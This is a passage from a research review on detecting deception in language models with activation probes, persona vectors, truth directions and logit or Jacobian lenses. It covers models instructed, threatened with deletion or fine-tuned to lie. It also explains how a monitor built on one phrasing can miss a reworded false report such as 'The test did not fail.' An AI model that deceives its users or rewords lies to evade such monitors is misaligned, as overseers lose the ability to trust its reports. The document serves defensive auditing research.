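The last result shows how a change of instructions can improve a failing probe, but the starting AUC of 0.374 is below chance. The default probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.626, achieving about three quarters of the improvement without new instructions. However, an auditor couldn't have known to reverse the scores without answers already labeled honest or deceptive. Leaving out the test set behind this result reduces the mean gain from 0.108 to 0.084.

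One example suggests why the default probe made errors. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model truthfully answered yes. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe built from instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond when a model fails to act as its role requires. This is a plausible side effect of the default wording, because pretending to be a deceptive person is also playing a role.

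Choosing the best of 16 probes after the fact also favours probes that scored well by luck. With about 200 answers in the pressured-lying set, a measured AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.036. If all 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 0.06 better than it was. The actual errors are correlated, so the effect is smaller. To check for luck, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each test set and ranked the probes again on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The result was stable for pressured lying, where the same probe won in nine of ten random splits, but much less stable for repeated lies, where the rank correlation between halves was only 0.20.

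Probes trained directly on part of each test set did far better, with AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. They may have learned features specific to those sets, but the activations clearly contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, and the directions built from instructions missed much of it.

### Separating the phrasing from the kind of deception

The instructions explain 70.6% of the variance, but this doesn't show that phrasing decides everything, because the instructions also ask for different behaviour. The instruction for a white lie tells the model to spare someone's feelings, and the one for forgery tells it to fabricate details or evidence. Since the taxonomy has just one wording for each kind of deception, its pairs can't show how much two wordings of the same kind would differ.

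The 34 framing pairs are closer to a test of phrasing. The appendix lists them in seven groups.

| Group | Number | Example of the honest half |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 5 | "You are a helpful and forthright AI." |
| Role | 5 | "Your role is to provide factual and accurate information." |
| Direct instruction | 5 | "Always tell the truth." |
| Mixed | 5 | An identity followed by an instruction |
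| Repetition | 5 | "Be honest." several times over |
| Long form | 5 | Several sentences about accuracy and trust |
| Baseline | 4 | The default pair and three others |

Many of these instructions also differ in meaning. "Provide inaccurate information" isn't an instruction to deceive, since an incompetent assistant would also give inaccurate information. "Helpful and misleading" suggests true statements that leave a false impression. The cleanest comparison is between "Provide accurate information" and the same sentence repeated five times, because the repetition adds words without changing the request.

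The paper doesn't give an AUC for each of the 34 pairs. Its best single pair, with an AUC of 0.721, was chosen without the taxonomy, so it presumably comes from this group. If so, choosing a better framing improved on the default by 0.032 on average. That gain is for one pair and doesn't measure how much the other 33 differed from each other. Anyone with the 2,000 scores could estimate the effect of phrasing much better by repeating the analysis of variance on the framing pairs alone.

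The taxonomy probes offer indirect evidence that different words can lead to nearly the same detector. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores the probes gave to the same answers and grouped the probes by correlation.

| Group | Instructions about | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks, white lies | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths, lying under pressure | 0.53 |
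| 3 | Backstabbing, hoaxes, pretence | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit evidence | – |

The controls formed a separate group. In the first group, an instruction to dodge the question and one to invent problems produced closely matching scores. If much of the variation in AUC is between groups like these, most rewordings within a group would change the AUC little, although highly correlated probes can still have somewhat different AUCs.

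But an auditor couldn't have predicted the groups from the wording. The forgery instruction is to fabricate details or evidence to make an answer more credible, and the counterfeit instruction is to make up fake sources or evidence to support a claim. These are close to paraphrases, yet the forgery probe is grouped with white lies and the counterfeit probe is on its own. The difference may come from the honest instructions they are paired with. One is for the model to admit when it can't verify something, and the other is for it to cite only sources that exist.

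Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether each probe was best at detecting its own kind of deception. For each of the 16 kinds, they generated honest and deceptive answers using prompts worded differently from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, compared with an expected three if the probes were interchangeable, and it beat the default probe for 12. The kind of deception a probe is trained on therefore affects what it detects. The near-perfect AUCs for evasion (0.999), hoaxes (0.993) and forgery (0.989) are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because many of the other probes also did well on those sets.

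### Recognising an instruction or recognising a lie

A probe trained on inserted replies has no examples of the model lying in its training data. It learns only whether the instruction was deceptive, and researchers hope that the same direction will identify deceptive answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined this assumption in a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

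Suppose the model writes its own answers to rivals, half of them under an honest instruction and half under a deceptive one. If it lies at rate h under the first and at rate d under the second, "the instruction was deceptive" and "the answer is false" agree in a proportion

γ = ½ · [(1 − h) + d]

of cases. Llama 3.1 8B lied 12% of the time under one honest instruction and 69% under its deceptive counterpart, so γ was 0.785. A perfectly obedient model has h = 0, d = 1 and γ = 1. The two descriptions then match in every case, and no amount of data from that experiment can show which of them the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

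Aliasing also affects probes trained on true and false answers. Jayabahu studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. When the model talks to an ally, the true value and the value it is supposed to report are the same. A probe trained to detect the true value in conversations with allies had a final-layer AUC of 0.006 when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe would have scored 0.994 if its target had been the value the model was supposed to report.

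An AUC far below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu cites the AUC of 0.374 for pressured lying as a similar published result but doesn't claim that aliasing caused it. The remedy has limits. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples and needed lies that someone had already identified. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe might have been reading a stored copy of it.

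The same study contains the most direct test of new instruction wordings. Jayabahu wrote five instruction pairs, trained a probe on four and measured how well it recognised the deceptive instruction in the fifth. Four of the five pairs used opposed terms, such as truth and falsehood or disclose and withhold, while the other avoided such terms and only specified which value to report.

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | AUC on the four pairs with opposed terms | AUC on the pair without them |
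|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.969–1.000 | 0.404 |
| 16 | 0.825–1.000 | 0.501 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 32 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.974 |
| 42 (final) | 0.942–1.000 | 0.867 |

In the early layers the probe fails without the opposed terms, so it seems to depend on them. By layer 24 it works on every wording. Jayabahu trained on one wording at a time and tested on another, and at layer 20 every combination scored at least 0.96. Natarajan and colleagues compared layers 20, 25 and 31 of the same model in their analysis of variance and used only layer 20 afterwards. Jayabahu's result makes it less likely that their probes varied so much because the model represents a deceptive instruction completely differently when it is reworded, though the two studies read the activations at different tokens.

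Recognising lies was much harder. Jayabahu tested whether the probe gave higher scores when the model followed a deceptive instruction to lie to a rival than when it did not. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and true answers for a fair test. In the final layer, the AUC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, and the two results fell on opposite sides of 0.5 in four of the five layers tested. The two probes differed in both their training and test wordings, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Either way, a probe that recognised unfamiliar instructions almost perfectly could rank lies below true answers.

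Retraining a probe can also make a change in wording look like a change in the model. Jayabahu reworded the instruction to deceive rivals in 14 ways without changing the model, Llama 3.1 8B. When he trained a new truth probe for each wording, the AUCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe, trained once on a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe and the fixed probe both classified the ally conversations perfectly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rival conversations. An auditor who saw only the new probes' results could wrongly conclude that some wordings had made the model conceal the truth.

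### Deception without an instruction

A deployed model that deceives a user has usually not been told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. The other set used scenarios that gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged whether it had deceived.

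Luikham computed a direction for each set by subtracting the mean activations of honest responses from those of deceptive ones. At layer 35, the cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Random directions would average about 0.01, so the two are clearly related. But a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and under the rough model used earlier for label searches, the ten features closest to one direction and the ten closest to the other would share only about 0.3 features on average.

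Probes transferred better than these angles might suggest. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous deception. The probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Distinguishing between kinds of deception was harder. A classifier trained on instructed responses correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, while one trained on spontaneous responses identified 93% and 77%. Instructions that name a kind of deception may therefore help to detect deception in general without helping to recognise that kind when it occurs spontaneously.

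Luikham found that directions from instructed deception generally worked better for steering than directions from spontaneous deception. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission on spontaneous prompts, however, the spontaneous direction was better at both increasing and reducing it. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUC 0.604), so an auditor shouldn't assume that a direction that changes behaviour is also a good detector.

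These results come from one model, with scenarios written by GPT-5 mini and a judge that agreed with a human on 82% to 85% of ratings. The instructed responses also counted as honest or deceptive based on the instruction, regardless of what the model wrote. Luikham suggests that the noisier spontaneous examples may have made the probe rely less on features of a particular setting, which would partly explain why it transferred so well.

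Researchers can also let the model choose whether to lie. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) did this in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, using models that write out their reasoning. In one prompt, they told the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth, and in another they made no threat. The resulting deception vectors detected lies with 89% accuracy. Here too, the prompts differ in more than honesty. The threatening one mentions deletion and includes the detail that the user doesn't know about the arrangement, so the vectors could partly represent a threat or a secret.

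### Persona vectors

To build a persona vector, the auditor starts with a description of a trait, and a language model writes the opposing instructions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced these vectors, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of instructions that encourage or suppress the trait, 40 questions that might bring it out, and a scoring guide.
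2. The model under study answers half of the questions under each instruction, and the rest are kept for testing.
3. The persona vector is the mean activation over responses that express the trait minus the mean over responses that don't.
4. The researchers choose the layer at which adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most.

The model writes these responses itself, unlike the inserted replies used for deception probes, so the vector can reflect the behaviour as well as the instruction. As with contrast search, the vector can also pick up words that occur more often in one kind of response.

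Using five pairs should reduce the influence of any one wording. Suppose each pair produces the same trait vector plus a wording effect that is s times as long, and that the wording effects are at right angles to the trait vector and to one another. Two vectors, each averaged over n different pairs, then have a cosine similarity of

1 / (1 + s²/n).

If s = 1, two vectors that each come from a single pair have a cosine of 0.5, and two vectors that are each averaged over five pairs have a cosine of 0.83. In practice, one language model writes all five pairs from the same description, so they probably share some wording effects that averaging can't remove.

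Several later studies apply the same procedure to many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it to audit open models for 53 traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts with 240 traits and keeps only those whose instructions change the judge's score by at least 50 points out of 100 often enough. This filter removes wordings that don't work, but it could also remove a trait the model has learned not to display on request. Feng and colleagues found that a vector for self-interest raised the judge's score only from 8 to 21 even at double strength, which they attribute to safety training.

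Feng and colleagues also varied which language model wrote the instructions. On a test of personality control in Llama 3 8B, vectors built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's instructions scored 9.60, and vectors built from a much smaller Qwen model's instructions scored 8.93. Simply prompting for the trait scored 8.39. Both models' instructions produced usable vectors, but the comparison covers only the effect on behaviour and doesn't show whether the vectors pointed in the same direction.

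In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, though each often had the opposite effect on individual examples. None was clearly best, and vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions. If two vectors were nearly at right angles, a search for the features closest to each would return almost entirely different lists, even if both steered about equally well.

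The format of the examples matters too. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built vectors for "evil" in OLMo 3 7B from dialogues, stories and descriptions of a character. They measured how much each vector raised a judge's score for evil (out of 100) when the model wrote in each format.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
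|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every vector raised the score in every format, although the effect of the dialogue vector on stories could have been chance (p = 0.064). Matching the vector's format to the test format didn't reliably help, since the story vector worked best on dialogues. In the responses used to build the description vectors, harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure were more common than harm out of wounded pride or moral conviction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this may partly reflect which kinds of evil their prompts invited.

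These experiments change the author of the instructions, the type of prompt or the format of the examples, but not the trait description, which is the part an auditor writes. "Makes statements it believes to be false" and "leaves users with false beliefs" could both describe deception, but only the second clearly includes omission. To test how much this matters, researchers could run the procedure several times with each description and compare the resulting vectors. If vectors from different descriptions were no further apart than vectors from repeated runs of one description, the wording would have made little difference.

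## When the text being checked is reworded

An auditor may build a detector from one set of sentences and then use it on text that makes the same claims in different words. Most research on this problem is about truth probes, which use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. A false statement isn't always a lie, because the model may be mistaken, but researchers can collect false statements much more easily than lies.

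A truth probe can fail on reworded text because the model separates true statements from false ones along a different direction from the one the probe learned, or because the rewording weakened the separation. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a second probe on the reworded text.

The table gives an invented example. In the original wording, the average true statement and the average false one are two standard deviations apart, and the scatter is equal in all directions.

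| Effect of the rewording on the gap | AUC of original probe | AUC of retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Turns by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Turns by 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Reverses | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Shrinks to a quarter | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The model has lost information only in the last row, even though the original probe does worse in the two rows above it. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting scores for both a fixed direction and retrained probes before concluding that the model's representation has changed.

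### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. After training on statements about six other subjects, the probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing. Accuracy on statements about companies was 72–77% for the originals and 43–56% for the negated versions. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to 53–60%.

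Unlike a paraphrase, negation makes a true statement false, so a good probe should reverse its verdict. A probe unaffected by "not" would have been correct about 18% of the time. The actual probes partly accounted for the word.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains such failures with two directions. One, here called g, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other, s, separates statements by whether they would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but it becomes true without "not". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found separate directions of both kinds in Llama 2.

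For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is g + s. For negated ones it is g − s. If a probe trained on affirmative statements uses the direction g + s, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(g + s) · (g − s) = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖².

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than s, and gives reversed verdicts if s is longer.

Whether s or g is longer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers g was stronger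 and the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

The model matters too, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even on late layers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the negation test on eight Llama models, with six topics each. Probes transferred to negated statements on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

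They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B only at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found g and s about equally strong. The formula predicts a gap near zero in that case, so a mixed result is unsurprising. Testing a later layer might have given better results.

### Typos, unusual word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined whether the separation itself survives when statements are altered. They both trained and tested probes on the altered versions, analysing more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families.

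They added between one and five typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used its average perplexity. For a statement of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. An OLMo model with public training data had lower perplexity on statements whose word sequences were more common in that data (correlation −0.69).

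Two of the three detection methods were probes on the activations, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. On the unaltered True-False dataset, which consists of simple factual statements, all three had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC then tended to fall as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes for the same model. (The paper's main text swaps the two activation probes' slopes for True-False, so these come from its appendix.)

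| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA (questions needing some reasoning) | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

A standardised slope usually gives the change in one quantity, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation. If the AUCs of the altered datasets had a standard deviation of 0.05, a slope of −0.43 would mean that AUC falls by about 0.02 when perplexity rises by one standard deviation. But with a single predictor, this slope equals the correlation, which can't be below −1, so Haller and colleagues must have scaled their variables in some other way, perhaps using standard deviations from several datasets or models together. In another of their analyses, the slope is −0.53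 for the same model and type of probe on MMLU. The slopes can show which method or dataset degraded faster within one analysis, but they can't be converted into AUC points.

A slope can be flat because the probe performed poorly from the start, not because the representation is robust. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison because its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, which may mean it never worked.

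Larger models were not reliably more robust. On True-False, the non-linear probe had a slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the steepest of any model, compared with −0.43 for the 8B version. With P(True), the 70B model had the shallower slope, at −0.37 compared with −0.64. The difference is odd because a model computes its answers from its activations. If the 70B model can still judge altered statements well when asked, its activations must contain the relevant information at some point.

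The choice of layers may explain the conflict. For all but the smallest model, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. These cover the second half of the 32-layer 8B model, but in the 80-layer 70B model they leave out everything between layer 28 and the last eight layers. That gap includes layer 33, which Bao and colleagues found separated true from false best. The steep slope may therefore partly reflect probes at poorly chosen layers.

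Negation hardly changed the AUC of retrained activation probes, at least on True-False with Llama 3.1 8B. The model still separated true negated statements from false ones, so Levinstein and Herrmann's result probably reflects the direction their probes had learned. Translation, by contrast, lowered the AUC substantially without measurably raising perplexity, so an auditor can't rely on perplexity alone to predict which text will cause problems.

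Some of the decline is legitimate, because a probe cannot recover information that the text no longer contains. A typo in a city's name, for example, can make a statement ambiguous. Length may also matter. The slope was −2.04 for MMLU's high school world history questions and −0.57 for its sociology questions, which were about a tenth as long. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly, so it was not limited to hard questions.

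Haller and colleagues did not include ordinary paraphrases because they considered it hard to automatically generate ones that kept the meaning but were unfamiliar enough. Their study shows that noise and translation weaken the separation between true and false statements, but it doesn't show what happens when an auditor replaces "deceived" with "misled".

### A paraphrase test on models trained to give wrong answers

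Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested paraphrases, but only with a fixed probe. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained an "honest" version on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Zolfaghari then trained a probe to tell the two versions' activations apart.

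On questions from TruthfulQA, the best layer's AUC was 1.000 for four models and 0.9997 for the fifth. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari paraphrased 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three scores were 0.587, 0.593 and 0.579. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so most of the results are indistinguishable from guessing.

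Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased. But the test has no score for the same held-out questions in their original wording, so by itself it can't separate the effect of new wording from the effect of new questions. Other results in the study make new questions an unlikely cause. When Zolfaghari kept each question entirely in either the training or the test data, the AUC fell by at most 0.019. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also scored 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, where both the questions and the subjects were new.

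A change of adapters is harder to rule out. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and reports that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiments. If the probe came from one pair of adapters and the test activations from another, the test changed the models as well as the wording.

That could matter a lot, because LoRA training leaves a strong trace whatever the data. Zolfaghari trained two control adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The direction separating the controls had a cosine below 0.05 with the direction separating the honest and dishonest versions, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the trace and the honesty signal are largely separate. But each pair of adapters could leave a trace in a different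 direction, so the low cosine doesn't rule out that the honesty probe detected the trace left by the pair it was trained on.

A probe that relied on such a trace would transfer perfectly to new subjects with the same adapters, but would fail with new adapters even if the questions were unchanged. This explanation fits the results at least as well as an effect of phrasing does. It would also explain why replacing a few words reduced the probe's performance as much as translating the whole question twice. Running the replacement adapters on the original wording would show which explanation is correct.

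Zolfaghari did not retrain a probe on the paraphrases, so the study also can't show whether paraphrasing made the models themselves separate honest from dishonest answers less clearly. Zolfaghari points out that training a model on wrong answers doesn't necessarily produce one that knows the truth and hides it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) came closer to that case with 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning confirmed that they believed something other than what they said. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt, so training a model to lie can make a probe less reliable even without a paraphrase.

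### Changing the letter case of a template

A trivial formatting change can leave a model's answer the same while changing how the supporting words contribute to it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as letter case ("Answers" and "ANSWERS") and separators.

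An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. Let v be the model's log-odds of giving the correct answer when only certain words are visible. For the words "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, the interaction is

v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither).

For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of every subset in the same way. Qin and colleagues called an interaction stable if its sign stayed the same and its size neither doubled nor halved. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions were unstable. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

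Qin and colleagues calculated these interactions from the model's output scores after masking words, without reading any activations, so the interactions are not neurons or features. The calculation magnifies small changes in the scores when an interaction involves many words. If each score shifts by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, an interaction among m words shifts by about 2^(m/2)·σ, which is 2σ for two words and 16σ for eight. This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable.

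Larger models were more stable in this test, as they were with P(True). But an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model processed two versions of a text the same way, so an auditor can't use it to confirm that the same features were involved.

### Is there a general truth direction?

If a model had one direction for truth that worked for every kind of statement, auditors could find it once and use it on any wording. *Truth is Universal* makes the best-known case that such a direction exists. Its classifier, which accounts for negation, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. In a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 for a single axis and 0.989 for a full probe, so the axis captured most but not all of the signal.

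Other results suggest that models represent truth in a more complicated way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate detectors for true and false statements in 16 models, and the detectors' directions were not exact opposites. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe could be nearly perfect on simple facts and still fail on statements that required counting. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

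Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with statements that followed a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost at right angles. The directions for different wordings of the question, however, were closely aligned. Similarly, some probes in the previous section detected deceptive instructions in unfamiliar words.

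*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the user had asked for false statements, which made a true statement the unexpected response. A single probe trained on all these kinds of text did well on each of them.

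Ying and colleagues argue that earlier failures showed only that a probe trained on one kind of text had missed the general direction. This is a fair objection to treating poor transfer as proof that no general direction exists. But success with mixed training data doesn't prove that the model has a single concept of truth. If two kinds of statement had perpendicular truth directions, a probe halfway between them would still capture 71% of the gap between true and false statements of each kind. The steering results support this caution, because adding the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while adding the general one slightly reduced its performance.

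The same study offers a better way to compare two probes. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, although activations vary strongly in some and hardly at all in others. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

For example, the probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) give almost identical results when activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between them. This is because the probes differ only in the second dimension, which hardly varies. Their weighted cosine is 0.998, whereas their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes them appear nearly opposite. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

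Low ordinary cosines between directions built from different wordings may therefore overstate how differently the probes behave. But a search for the features closest to each probe normally uses the ordinary cosine, so it could still return very different lists, as with the steering vectors in the previous section.

### Features flagged on one phrasing

None of these studies searched for SAE features, but the same problems should affect features flagged by running example text. Suppose an auditor collects false reports such as "The test passed" and finds a feature that separates them from true ones. The feature might respond to false reports in general, or it might behave like s and respond only when the claim without "not" is false. The auditor can't tell which from the original examples, because none contains a negation.

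The difference appears when a test has failed and a model writes "The test did not fail." This is the same lie in other words, but the claim without "not", that the test failed, is true, so a feature of the second kind would stay inactive. If the test had passed, the same sentence would be honest, but the feature would be active. A monitor based on this feature would miss the lie and flag the honest report.

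If a flagged feature is inactive on a reworded lie, that shows only that this feature did not respond. The model may still represent the lie through other features. The sensitivity tests also showed that a feature can fail to activate on text similar to the text that usually activates it. Repeating the search on the reworded examples could show whether other features now represent the lie, much as retraining a probe can recover a separation that the original probe misses.

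It is still unclear how much ordinary paraphrasing changes which features are flagged. The evidence is strongest for negation and for adding a question before the text, neither of which is a simple change of synonym. I expect features from the middle or later layers of a capable model to be more stable under paraphrasing than Zolfaghari's scores suggest, because those scores may reflect a change of adapters. But an auditor who has tried only one phrasing can't assume that the same features would be flagged with others.

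## Reading activations with a word list or a question

An auditor can translate an activation into words instead of searching for components. One way is to compute which words in the model's vocabulary score highest for the activation, then look for hazardous ones. Another is to train a second language model to describe activations or answer questions about them. With either method, the auditor's choice of words can change the result for the same activation.

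### From an activation to word scores

A language model picks its next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with an activation h from an earlier layer. As Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines it, the lens returns the tokens with the highest scores in

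W_U · norm(h),

where norm is the model's last rescaling step and each row of the matrix W_U is one token's vector. The score for "phishing" is therefore a dot product with a fixed vector, much like the score for a query in an embedding search.

The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation h as if it had reached the last layer. A Jacobian lens estimates what the remaining layers would do to h by multiplying it by a matrix J. This matrix approximates how small changes in h affect the final activation, averaged over many ordinary texts. Both lenses score single tokens, so a phrase such as "withholding information" can't appear in the results.

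### DangerLens

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a Jacobian lens to compare models that refuse harmful requests equally often. They gave one copy of a Qwen1.5 model safety training on 1,000 requests. They trained another copy to comply with those requests before giving it the same safety training. On average, both complied with fewer than 0.5% of the requests in a standard test. But after retraining on 200 harmful answers, the 4-billion-parameter copy that had only received safety training complied with 33%, while the other complied with 45%, a gap that had closed by 800 answers.

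The researchers tested whether the lens could reveal this difference before the retraining. They used 800 requests, 100 for each of eight hazards: physical harm, self-harm, exploitation, privacy abuse, cyber abuse, economic wrongdoing, deceptive influence and identity-targeted abuse. At four points in each answer, they took the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each layer.

The researchers used a language model, not a fixed list of hazard terms, to judge each word alongside the request. The model first scored whether the word named a concrete and relevant harm, then assigned it one of six roles. Words counted only if they described a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, which excluded words for recognising or preventing harm. Because the model saw the request, the method could count words that few hazard lists would include, such as "secret" for a request to help cheat on a calculus test and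 "discreet" for one about hiding a camera in a neighbour's house. These examples illustrate the method but aren't a test of it, because the researchers selected them partly for words that also appeared in later harmful answers.

Across three training runs, the largest average difference between the copies was 0.106 harmful words per list, or about one extra word per nine lists. For deceptive influence, the difference ranged from 0.022 to 0.109 across model sizes. The researchers then varied the measurement in one run per size.

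| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens for each copy, top 20 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Same lens, top 10 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| One Jacobian lens for both copies, top 20 | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens, top 20 | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

Halving the list left slightly more than half of the difference, so the extra harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the top 20. The choice of lens mattered more, changing the difference almost sixfold for the 4B model. For the smallest model, the logit lens showed no clear difference. Fitting the 4B lenses on other texts changed the result by at most 0.004. The wording of the requests and the judge's instructions stayed the same in all these tests, so they don't show how much either wording affects the count.

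A human audit checked the relevance scores on 700 request-word pairs. The main annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms that the judge had marked as concrete harms, so the judge seldom mistook a harmless word for an explicit hazard. This result doesn't show how many harmful words the judge missed. A second annotator rated 100 of the pairs, and the two annotators agreed on 94% of them under a rule that tolerated some differences on the three-point scale. The audit didn't cover the roles.

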